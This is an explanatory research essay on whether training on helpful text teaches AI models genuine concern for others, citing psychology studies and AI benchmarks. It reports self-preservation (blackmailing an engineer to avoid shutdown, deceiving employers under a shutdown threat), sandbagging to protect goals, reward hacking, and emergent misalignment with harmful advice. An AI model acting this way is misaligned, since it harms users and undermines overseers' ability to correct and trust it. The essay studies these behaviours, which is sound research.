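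Votes, learning and fun are different because a person who scrolls past a question misses the ones that answering it would bring. For Ben, *p*₀ is zero, so being able to scroll past doesn't weaken his reason to answer. Forum help is therefore evidence against guilt and social pressure as motives, but not against the rewards that surveys and the study of job changers suggest are common online.

Some people on forums can't leave so easily. An expert who posts regularly may worry that others will notice their silence, and a helper who has already replied may feel awkward ignoring a follow-up question addressed to them. Ben may answer a late follow-up only to avoid seeming rude, so the reply is weaker evidence of concern than it looks.

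Paid support staff have even less choice, since they could lose their jobs for ignoring a customer. Their answers are like help from a student who would otherwise have to watch all ten rounds. An assistant in post-training is in a similar position, because it can refuse a request but can't ignore one unnoticed.

### Does cheap help predict costly help?

Even if an easy answer proves little about its writer, the people who write such answers might also make sacrifices to help others. A model that learned its character from them would then have learned from people who care. This argument requires the same individuals to be generous both when helping is easy and when it requires sacrifice.

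In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand had 576 people play four games in which they could give up small sums to benefit others. People who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the others. The researchers called this the "cooperative phenotype", a general and lasting inclination to give something up to help others. A later study of more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States also found that cooperation was stable across settings and over time.

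But all these games involve windfall money, anonymous partners and an experimenter's instructions, so people may be consistent only in such situations. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, tested this with 276 people in Miami. Participants played several rounds of the dictator game, with at most a dollar to give away in each, and both sides of a trust game, in which any money the first player sends is tripled and the second decides how much to return. Afterwards they could donate their winnings to charity.

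Participants also reported how often they did things like volunteering or helping an acquaintance move house, and 587 friends, relatives and partners rated the participants they knew. Correlations run from 0, for no relationship, to 1, for a perfect one.

| What McAuliffe and colleagues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Generosity in one game and in another | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| Generosity in a game and donations to charity | 0.28 to 0.44 |
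| General generosity in the games and everyday helping, by own report | 0.20 |
| General generosity in the games and everyday helping, by others' report | 0.17 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 between games means that someone who is more generous than average in one game has about a 67% chance of being more generous than average in another. With a correlation of 0.2 between games and daily life, the same person has about a 56% chance of helping more than average in daily life, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

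The weak link between play and everyday helping was no longer significant when 200 participants returned at least a week later and played again, though their play still predicted how trustworthy other people thought they were. They had also become less generous, giving 38% of their winnings to charity instead of 54%. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience with the games may change what the games measure.

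They also point out that one act is a poor guide to someone's character, and that many acts from dissimilar situations would be a better guide. A hundred forum answers by one person are many acts from nearly the same situation. Those answers could show very accurately how the person behaves on forums and still leave it unclear whether the person would drive a neighbour to hospital at night.

None of these measures involves much sacrifice. To study people who have made large ones, psychologists have turned to those who give a kidney to a stranger. They undergo surgery for someone they have never met. Most people become less generous as the recipient becomes more distant from them socially, a pattern called *social discounting*. A common formula for it is

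*v* = *V* ÷ (1 + *kN*),

where *N* is the recipient's social distance, *V* the most that the giver would give up for anyone, *v* the amount that the giver would give up for this recipient, and *k* how steeply generosity falls. With *k* at 0.05, a person would give up about 95% of *V* for someone at distance 1, their closest friend or relative, but only 17% for a near stranger at distance 100. With *k* at 0.01, the figure for the stranger is 50%.

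The psychologists Kruti Vekaria and Abigail Marsh compared 21 kidney donors with 39 other people on a computer task of this kind, and the donors discounted distant people's welfare much less (Georgetown University, 2017). In *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists’ generosity for socially distant others*, Rhoads and colleagues used brain scans to test whether such donors really value strangers more or are just better at overcoming selfishness. The results supported the first explanation. Warm feeling may not be the only source of such concern. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, studied donors and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and argue that empathy and reasoning support each other.

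Kidney donors are not simply more willing than others to give something up for the common good. Some researchers see paying to punish an unfair person as altruistic, because it may protect that person's next partner. But Georgetown University reports that donors punished unfairness no more than other people did.

These studies start with people who made a large sacrifice and find that they are also generous when giving requires little sacrifice. The hope about forum text depends on the reverse inference, that people who are generous when it requires little would also make a large sacrifice, which doesn't follow from these findings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 would give a kidney to a stranger, and that 80% of such people share generously in a money task, compared with 40% of everyone else. A generous choice would then double the chance that someone is a potential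 donor, but only to about 2 in 10,000.

In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues compared 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with each donor's closest friend or relative, and found the two groups similarly altruistic. Unless most of these friends and relatives had also given a kidney to a stranger, many people are as generous as the donors when giving requires little sacrifice but never donate a kidney to a stranger.

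Donating a kidney is also a far greater sacrifice than the argument about cheap help requires of a sincere helper. Telling a customer not to buy, or spending an evening on a stranger's problem, would be a fairer comparison. None of these studies tracked whether people who help on forums also make these smaller sacrifices, so the correlation that matters most is unknown.

### When people who care don't help

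Research on environmental behaviour suggests that concern may show up mainly when acting on it is easy. *Green and Greenback* (Diekmann and Preisendörfer, 2003) presents the *low-cost hypothesis*, which holds that environmental concern affects behaviour less as the behaviour becomes more costly or inconvenient. For example, concern might be a much better predictor of whether people sort their rubbish than of whether they give up their car. A survey of 2,307 people in Germany supported the hypothesis. A later online experiment with real money at stake also found that environmental attitudes affected behaviour only when acting on them cost little.

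The rule for when people help allows both this result and the claim that help that requires little sacrifice reveals nothing about whether the helper cares, though the two seem to contradict each other. In a hypothetical population, some people have welfare trade-off ratios spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, while others have a ratio of exactly 0. Helping saves the recipient an hour, and everyone enjoys helping as much as two minutes of free time.

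| Time that helping takes | People who care who help | Indifferent people who help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 88% | 0% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 0% |
| 40 minutes | 0% | 0% |

At one minute, enjoyment is enough to make people help, so concern makes no difference. Concern matters most at five minutes. After that its effect shrinks, as the low-cost hypothesis predicts, because fewer and fewer people care enough to help. Recycling may be like the five-minute case for many households, since it is a mild nuisance with little reward. Answering a forum question is more like the one-minute case if the writer enjoys it.

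Refusing to help is weaker evidence of indifference when the help takes more time. If caring and indifferent people are equally common, someone who won't spend five minutes helping is eight times as likely to be indifferent as to care. At 20 minutes that ratio falls to 1.3, and at 40 minutes a refusal is no evidence either way.

The prospect of more pain may also change what people feel. In a 1983 experiment, Batson, O'Quin and colleagues made the shocks sound much worse. People who had reported mostly empathy then helped less when they could easily leave, as did those who had mostly felt upset. The researchers concluded that worry about oneself can displace concern for someone else. These people may have felt real concern a few minutes earlier, then lost it when they thought about that much pain.

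Some researchers question the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that concern matters less as costs rise. Neumann and Mehlkop (2016), in *Pro-Environmental Behavior in High Cost Situations*, contrast it with dual-process theories, in which people with strong convictions may act without weighing the costs. Concern would then matter more when costs are high, because they would deter only people without strong convictions. *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior* describes a third possibility, that the effects of attitudes and costs simply add up, so concern makes the same difference at any cost.

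Kidney donors may be people who still act on their concern when helping requires a large sacrifice, while the low-cost hypothesis describes the average person. A model that has learned from average helpers could therefore have learned real concern that it stops acting on when helping becomes too demanding. The best test of whether such a helper cares at all is a case where helping takes slightly more effort than the personal benefit would justify.

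## Can training text supply the cases that cheap help leaves out?

Forums contain few cases in which the helper loses more than they gain. But help pages are only a small part of the web, and much of the rest describes people who lost a lot by being kind or loyal.

### Sacrifice and betrayal in print

The parable of the Good Samaritan tells such a story in a few sentences. Robbers leave a traveller half dead beside a road. Two respectable men see him and walk past. Then a man from a group that the traveller's people despise bandages him, takes him to an inn, pays for his care and promises to cover any further expense. The traveller has nothing to repay them with, and all three men are free to leave, like the students in Batson's experiment who could stop watching Elaine's shocks.

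Biographies describe such choices at greater length. Chiune Sugihara, for example, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania, issued transit visas to thousands of Jewish refugees in 1940 against his government's instructions. A whistleblower's testimony may cover what she knew and what she stood to lose by revealing it. Advice columns supply smaller dilemmas, such as whether to keep driving a neighbour to hospital appointments when the neighbour no longer says thank you.

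Other texts describe trusted helpers who harmed the people they served. In 2000, an English jury convicted the family doctor Harold Shipman of murdering 15 patients. Many people in his town had thought he was an excellent doctor. In *Othello*, Iago ruins the general who keeps calling him honest. For much of a story like this, the traitor acts as a loyal helper would, and only later events show the difference.

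### Writing about a sacrifice is easy

A whistleblower's letter to a regulator is itself an act of help, and sending it may end her career. A journalist who profiles her spends a few days on the piece and is paid for it. Both texts concern her sacrifice, but only the letter is evidence that its writer was willing to make one.

Most accounts of sacrifice on the web are more like the profile. Ben could post a moving story about a retired engineer who spent Christmas Day fixing a widow's heating for free, and it would probably earn him more votes than his advice about filling valves. Even if the story described a sincere helper accurately, it would not be evidence that Ben was one.

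Writers also choose stories for their drama, which distorts how common each kind of person seems. In an invented example, suppose one home carer in 1,000 steals from clients. If newspapers report nine in ten of the thieves but only one in 200 of the honest carers, about 15% of the carers in the news are thieves. A model that treated the news as a fair sample would overestimate the share of carers who steal by a factor of about 150.

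The same preference for drama leaves out ordinary helpers. No newspaper would report that Ana spent two minutes on a follow-up question that nobody else would read, or that she gave up on a harder one after an hour. But small, unrewarded efforts like these are the best evidence of whether an average person cares at all.

### What a model can learn from other people's choices

Choosing stories for drama distorts how common thieves are more than how they behave. To predict the next page of a biography or a novel, a model has to estimate what a particular person would do given what they stand to lose. Marks and colleagues give an example from a version of Claude that had only been pretrained. In the story it was continuing, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model had David give her a lukewarm reference to protect his own ambitions.

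In the persona selection formula, stories like this help a model estimate P(*y* | *x*, *c*), the probability that a character *c* will do *y* in situation *x*, for situations that forum answers rarely cover. But they don't directly change P(*c*), the probability that the Assistant is that character. Knowing that David would put himself ahead of Linda is not evidence that the Assistant is like David.

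Learning how Ana and Ben would differ under pressure still matters for post-training, because without it no example could indicate which of them the model should act like. Once the model has learned the difference, a single well-chosen example can greatly change the odds that it acts like one rather than the other.

Real models may not keep the two factors so separate. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues that looked for the training documents that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert, so a story about someone else apparently affected what the model said about itself.

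The experiments in *Story Imprinting* suggest that some characters influence the assistant more than others. When helpers and the people asking for help had different verbal quirks, the assistant picked up the helpers' quirk in about 30% of conversations and the askers' quirk in about 20%. In another experiment, two sets of helpers differed only in their habits and in the university named on things like their mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant adopted the habit of helpers from prestigious universities such as Yale in 49.6% of conversations, and that of helpers from less prestigious ones in 21.7%. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans.

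If pretraining works in a similar way, a respected doctor who harms patients may influence the Assistant more than a farmer who hides refugees, because the doctor's role is closer to the Assistant's. Sugihara would be a closer match than the farmer, since he was an educated official whom strangers asked for help. Nobody has tested this on real biographies.

### Why one betrayal outweighs many kindnesses

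Developers can also put revealing examples directly into an assistant's later training. The best-known case is the insecure-code experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). Models trained on code that hid security holes from users also expressed a wish to harm people, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). This spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others is called *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

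A rough calculation shows why betrayal can have such a large effect. Suppose a well-meaning programmer would sabotage a stranger's code in one job out of 10,000, and a malicious one in one job out of ten. A single sabotaged job multiplies the odds of malice by 1,000. An honest job lowers them by only about 10%, because even the malicious programmer does honest work nine times out of ten. It would take 66 honest jobs to cancel one sabotage. If the malicious programmer is always honest when someone might check, honest jobs done under inspection can't cancel the sabotage. When the user has asked for insecure code, both programmers write it, so it is no evidence of malice.

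This explains why the model might become malicious about code, but not why the malice would spread to medical advice. Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, offered an explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A person who is kind and honest about everything except Python would be very odd, and the pretraining text would contain few such people. A generally bad character is more probable before the model sees the examples, and fits them just as well. On this account, stories about people like Iago contribute to the result, because a model learns from them that someone who betrays a friend in one way is likely to betray friends in other ways.

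Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied between test questions, and that a model's internal activations before the narrow training partly predicted its answers afterwards. The effect is also less reliable when models learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce it in open models. The models consistently learned to cheat on coding tasks, but only some became broadly misaligned.

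Asking for the insecure code does not remove the effect entirely either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they added a note saying that the answer was for teaching materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same note, the rate stayed near zero for a model trained on secure code.

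GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which contained fish and a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model then behaved well on general questions. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It had learned a character that was harmful only in some settings. Examples of ordinary kindness could therefore teach a model when a treacherous helper behaves well, without removing the treachery.

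None of these experiments distinguishes Ana from Ben. Neither would poison a recipe, Ana because it would hurt someone and Ben because it would ruin his reputation. The experiments do show that a revealing example can have a large influence when the characters would behave differently. An example that favoured Ana over Ben would have to show help that Ben would not give, such as an assistant advising a user not to buy its own developer's product.

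Evans expects the effects of training on narrow good behaviour to spread as well, and there is some support for this. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health made one model behave better on tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception. But he points out that there are many ways to be bad, while developers want a very specific kind of good character. Ben gives good health advice too, so a general improvement could make an assistant more like him.

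### A few revealing examples among thousands

The closest experiment to the case of Ana and Ben uses a model that assigns ships to trade routes. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented two motives for the model, following a charter of seven rules and making the most profit. They trained a separate copy of GLM-4.5-Air for each motive, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who acted on it. This stage, between pretraining and the final training, is called *midtraining*.

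Both copies then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples, like the boiler answer, fitted either motive. When the researchers later tested both copies on cases where the motives conflicted, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time.

So earlier text about motives can settle what later behaviour leaves open. This gives some reason to hope that stories about caring people will make an assistant like Ana. But the documents consistently described one motive, and they described it in dispatchers, the role the model later played. Ordinary pretraining text describes many kinds of helper and rarely indicates which kind the Assistant is.

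The effect was also fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer favoured profit over the charter. The copy that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. In the reverse test, the same number of examples favouring the charter cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

The crew that satisfied the charter usually cost more than the cheapest one, by about half on average. After the ambiguous examples alone, the model chose that crew at about the same rate even as the price difference grew. After the 2% of conflicting examples, it chose that crew much less often at higher prices. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking the model what it valued would not have revealed the change.

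Baines and colleagues also tested how well a model learns a rule that its final training never demonstrates. Documents about the charter raised obedience to two such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. The gain was smaller when the documents explained those two rules but gave no examples of anyone following them. If that holds for concern too, a detailed account of what a rescuer did may teach a model more than an essay praising rescuers.

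### Accounts of good and bad AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether accounts of conduct affect a model when they make up only a small part of its training text. The researchers trained several models on a small scale by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they kept it and added invented documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

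The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one that would give the AI something useful, such as more resources or protection from being shut down. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered | Bad choices after post-training, situations covered |
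|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Accounts of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures after post-training come from tests in which the instructions told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Accounts of good AIs had a much larger effect than accounts of bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

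The model trained on text about bad AIs throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training when a model already represents it clearly. That fits the idea that stories of betrayal can be useful because they teach a model what to avoid. But models trained on such text only near the end of pretraining still made bad choices more than 40% of the time after post-training, so timing matters and the explanation is uncertain.

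The researchers in this study also added well-behaved AI companions to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, but these stories improved the models' choices far less than the direct accounts did. The novels contained a lot of plot and scenery, and they were much less like the test questions. Accounts of good AIs did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

Larger models with more post-training may respond differently. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* applied the method to a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The effects of the bad accounts tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length, and the good accounts did not improve its behaviour in more realistic conversations and tasks. Like cheap help, choosing the good option in a short written dilemma requires no sacrifice from the model.

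### Training a model to help with everything

Developers sometimes train *helpful-only* models, which comply with any request, however harmful. Safety researchers use them to find out what a model could do if it never refused. They are an unusual case for the argument about cheap help because their training rewards help and removes refusal, one of the main signs of concern for anyone besides the user.

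Researchers who tested several such models in 2026 found a range of problems. One based on Alibaba's Qwen wished for world domination and suggested crimes to users. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally wished for fewer restrictions so it could help people better. Most of the models agreed with users' delusions, and some helped with a harmful request and then said they regretted it. Many of the same problems appeared when the researchers trained their own models only to stop refusing, but not when they trained models on a similar amount of harmless material.

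Someone who will help anybody with anything, including poisoning a roommate, probably doesn't care what happens to other people. The persona selection model therefore suggests that training a language model to give such help would make an uncaring character more probable, even though every training example shows someone being helpful.

The same researchers tried *character training*, which teaches a model a described personality as well as individual replies. They wrote a constitution for a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on questions about it, and some models also on invented documents based on it. These models showed less emergent misalignment than models trained only not to refuse, and they rarely expressed regret about helping. They were also better at refusing harmful requests when instructed to. However, they still often agreed with delusions, and those trained on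 the documents sometimes deliberately did badly on arithmetic tests to protect their goals.

Character training did not restore warmth. In one test, a user mentioned something painful, such as a breakup or a death, and then asked an unrelated question. Ordinary assistants almost always expressed sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models just answered. An instruction to show empathy brought back some of the sympathy. So a model can be very willing to help and show little sign of concern. But a sympathetic sentence takes no more effort than Ben's friendly last line, so it does not show that the concern has returned.

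### Caring characters and convincing portraits

Someone could accept all this evidence and still object that invented stories about people who make sacrifices for others teach a model to write about caring people without teaching it to care. Marks and colleagues note that continuing a story requires modeling its implicit author as well as its characters. If the Assistant resembles the author, it may learn to describe devotion movingly while caring no more than Ben does about the widow in his Christmas story.

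*Story Imprinting* provides some evidence against this version of the objection. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant wrote one, so the assistant was the author. Yet in later conversations it took on the preferences of the helpers in the stories and their habit of giving harmful advice after an insult, mostly without slipping into storytelling.

Anthropic has tried a similar approach with Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The stories described a character's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Many were about ordinary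 difficult conversations, so they covered some of the undramatic cases that newspapers leave out.

In another of their experiments, training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a tempting but unethical option cut bad behaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A good explanation fits fewer characters than a refusal alone, which could also come from one that didn't notice the opportunity. But Ben could also write a good explanation if readers rewarded it.

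Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice provided better evidence of a general change. It used only 3 million tokens but worked about as well as training on a much larger set of examples that closely resembled the tests. It also led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. An assistant that had only memorised how to act in one kind of scene probably would not improve so much after practising a different one.

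Other results support the objection. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. They had learned much about a character called Claude but had not fully adopted its views.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a larger gap between what a model said and how further training changed it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented *reward hacking*, or cheating to get a high score, as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to approve of cheating and defended that view in debate. The researchers then trained it on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, hoping that its new view would keep the cheating from making its behaviour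 worse in general. Instead, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without being trained on the documents.

In a comparison experiment, models trained on documents that linked cheating with particular ethical views did adopt those views when they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. The effect on an assistant may therefore depend on what it already associates with helping. If it has learned that helpful people generally care, stories about people who give something up to help others would strengthen that association. If it has learned that helpful people mostly want approval, the stories would have to override that association, and the model might sound more caring without becoming so.

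None of these studies compared a caring character with an approval-seeking one that behaved the same way. Researchers could do this with the method in *Story Imprinting* by giving the same helpful dialogue two narrators, one hinting that the helper worries about the other person and the other that the helper wants praise. They could then train one assistant on each version and test both with users who would thank them for a comforting falsehood but be better off with the truth. A difference in the assistants' behavior would show that a model can learn the motive behind help as well as the help itself. If they behaved alike, stories of caring people would do much less to resolve the ambiguity of forum answers.

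## What do AI models do when helping or sparing others has a price?

A long answer on the home-repair forum takes Ana an evening to write. A language model can write the same answer without giving up free time or getting tired, and someone else pays for the electricity. To test whether a model will give something up for others, researchers therefore have to find something it can lose. They have mostly used its score on a task, a resource such as fuel, a goal assigned in its instructions, or its continued operation.

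For an AI model, a task score is the closest thing to Ben's votes. Post-training rewards replies that score well, so a character that formed around winning approval should be reluctant to give up a score. Fuel and money, by contrast, matter only for what a model can do with them, so a model with more fuel than it can use loses nothing by giving some away.

An assigned goal is like a job given by an employer. Suppose a model has instructions to raise a factory's output, and the fastest way will injure some of the workers. A model that chooses output may be putting its employer's wishes above the workers' safety, as an obedient clerk might. That choice isn't necessarily selfish, since the model gets nothing from the factory.

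A model's continued operation resembles a person's life or livelihood, but nobody knows whether the model has any stake in it. There are still two reasons to expect a model to act as if it did. A model can't pursue a goal once it's off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. Its training text also describes many people who don't want to die.

It is very unclear which losses a model would try to avoid, so a good test includes a check that the model treats the loss in question as something to avoid. One recent experiment used rocks for this check.

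### A pig, a rock and two units of fuel

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put language models in charge of tractors in a farm game. Each model ran two tractors that carried corn to a barn. The tractors steered themselves until a rock, a hay bale or an animal blocked the way. The model then chose whether to drive on, swerve using a stated amount of fuel, or leave the pasture altogether using a larger amount. Hitting a rock used 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor, while driving over a bale or an animal carried no penalty. Most swerves used 2 units. A fresh copy of the model made each decision, and a program counted the results.

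The briefing had two versions. In one, the model's crew would be scored on crops, teamwork and an undefined "morality". The neutral version left out morality. Both included an instruction to act as though the shift were real, and neither mentioned animals.

Nine models played 30 shifts each with the moral briefing. All avoided almost every rock, so they understood the prices and could steer. Their treatment of animals varied enormously from model to model.

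| Model | Animals driven over, moral briefing | Hay bales driven over, moral briefing | Animals driven over, neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | no valid run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
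| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Six of the models with valid runs of both kinds reason in writing before they answer. Five of these drove over fewer than 6% of the animals when morality counted, and all six drove over more than 84% when it didn't. With the moral briefing in place, removing the written reasoning raised the share of animals driven over from 4.5% to 94.3% for Haiku 4.5 and from 5.4% to 60.9% for GPT-5 mini.

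Sparing animals didn't interfere with the job. GPT-5.6 Terra killed three animals in 712 encounters and still harvested more of its own corn than any other model.

About 22% of the time, going round the animal used no extra fuel, but some models still drove over it. GPT-4o mini spared only two of the 164 animals it met. If it could have avoided about 22% of them without using extra fuel, it drove over at least 34 without saving any fuel. Its messages to the crew sound more careless than cruel, as in "Heading over the pig, delivering crops!" Anyone who thought an animal was there and had a welfare trade-off ratio even slightly above zero would have gone round it when that used no extra fuel.

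Brazilek and colleagues also raised the fuel needed to swerve from 1 unit to 8 for six of the models. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving took 1 unit and 38.7% when it took 8. This means it wouldn't spend even 1 unit in about one encounter in six and would spend 8 in about three out of five. In the rest, its choice depended on how much fuel swerving took. A person with a fixed ratio would spend up to a certain amount of fuel to spare a given animal, and no more. Sonnet 5's rate probably rose gradually because it is an average over different animals and over separate copies that reached different decisions.

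The other models reacted less. Terra's rate rose by about four percentage points and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. In a statistical analysis of all the prices between 2 and 8, the rate rose clearly with price for four of the six models. Sonnet 5 drove over about 0.5% more animals for each 1% increase in price.

The most surprising result came from four bullet points left in the briefing by mistake. They were about steering the tractor square by square, which models had done in an earlier version of the game. None mentioned animals, but one said that driving over anything except a rock carried no penalty. With these lines in the moral briefing, Sonnet 5 drove over 18% of animals and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39%. Without them, the rates were about 3% and 4%.

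Further runs with Gemini ruled out the simplest explanations. A block of text of the same length about things like the weather had no such effect, and neither did any one of the four points alone. The driving lines changed the model's reasoning. It mentioned morality in 65% of its encounters with animals, compared with 94% without the lines, and more often quoted the rule about flattening things. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the lines made the model act as a machine operator following a manual. If so, an assistant's concern for others may depend on which character its instructions bring out, and most workplace instructions are about the task.

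### What were the drivers protecting?

The moral briefing gives the model a private reward for sparing animals, which raises *p* in the notation used for forum helpers. The six reasoning models mostly behaved as Ben would, swerving when acting morally earned points and driving on when it didn't.

Taking a reward away is a good test of motive when helping requires little sacrifice, and here it required very little. A typical swerve used about 1% of a tank, fuel didn't count towards the score, and no tractor ever ran out, although the models had no way to predict that. Taken at face value, the neutral runs are therefore strong evidence that these models cared very little about the animals. DeepSeek V3.1's reasoning in one neutral run fits this. It included the question of whether the model was supposed to avoid animals and the observation that the briefing set no penalty. The model then drove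 over the pig.

If someone flattened a cartoon duck in a phone game, nobody would conclude that they dislike ducks. Similarly, asking a model to treat a shift as real doesn't make it believe that the shift is real. The model may also have taken the word "morality" as a reminder that consequences matter, not as a reward to earn. Brazilek and colleagues say that their results fit either interpretation. A briefing that described the animals' pain but didn't change the score would help to distinguish the two.

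Some details suggest that the models didn't spare animals mainly for the animals' sake. All nine drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and killed more boars than pigs. Farm animals belong to the farmer, so the models may partly have been protecting property, or they may have treated mice and opossums as pests. Their messages to their crews seldom gave the animal's own good as a reason for sparing it. Terra's did so most often, in 8% of its messages about animals.

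The same farm had a neighbour who also grew corn. Every model took some of the neighbour's corn, whichever briefing it had, and the moral briefing made no significant difference. The game had stopped the tractor for animals and offered a choice between accepting a loss and harming them, but it did not do this at the neighbour's fence. So these models may apply their idea of morality mainly when a prompt sets out a moral choice for them, whereas a person who cares notices some of those choices unprompted.

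The hay bales also help interpret the low kill rates. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided bales as carefully as animals and gave the same kind of reason for both, so its low kill rate is better evidence of caution than of concern for animals. Terra flattened 70% of the bales and almost none of the animals, so animals evidently mattered to its choices, at least once morality counted.

These results don't easily generalize to how models treat users. Many people who would do a lot for a neighbour eat pork, and a model could treat users and pigs just as differently. The experiment also ran in the summer of 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. Claude Opus 5 was available but isn't in the results, because a content filter left more than a quarter of its encounters without an answer.

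### People in the way of a target

In *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), the potential victims are people instead of animals, as they are in HarvestBench. A model managing a farm, hospital or bank must choose between an option that meets its target but harms some people and a safe option that misses the target. For example, the option that raises a farm's yield may leave some workers with minor injuries. The scenarios also give the model a stake of its own, such as avoiding termination or outperforming a rival system. In a parallel set of scenarios, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable furniture.

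| Model | Chose to spare people | Met the target at the furniture's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |

Sonnet 4 looks the kindest in the first column, but it was nearly as unwilling to damage a chair as to injure a worker. Its choices are therefore weak evidence about whether people in particular mattered to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro spared people far less often, but its choices depended much more on whether a person would be harmed. No model scored highly in both columns, as an ideal manager would.

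When Simhi and colleagues directly asked the models that harmed people how harmful the options were, their answers agreed with human judgments, so misunderstanding the situation does not explain their choices. Adding one sentence that stressed the importance of the target made some of them choose harm at least ten percentage points more often.

ManagerBench can't separate obedience from self-interest, because the target and the model's own stake always favoured the same option. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by adding and removing the stake. Its 35 scenarios give a model ordinary office work in fields such as finance, health care and law. During the work, the model comes across a threat to itself, such as a planned shutdown, a change to its goal or a cut to its resources. It also finds a chance to protect itself through misconduct, such as deceiving its employer.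 Ten models went through each scenario 25 times, and another AI model judged their actions.

| Model | Misconduct with threat and opening | Misconduct with the opening only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Like Batson's experiments with an easy or difficult escape, this design changes what a person or model stands to lose but keeps the act the same. The threat made a large difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Grok 4.20 misbehaved almost as often with nothing at stake, and GPT-5.4 mini slightly more often. If models misbehaved only to save themselves, the last column would be close to zero. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opening, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs.

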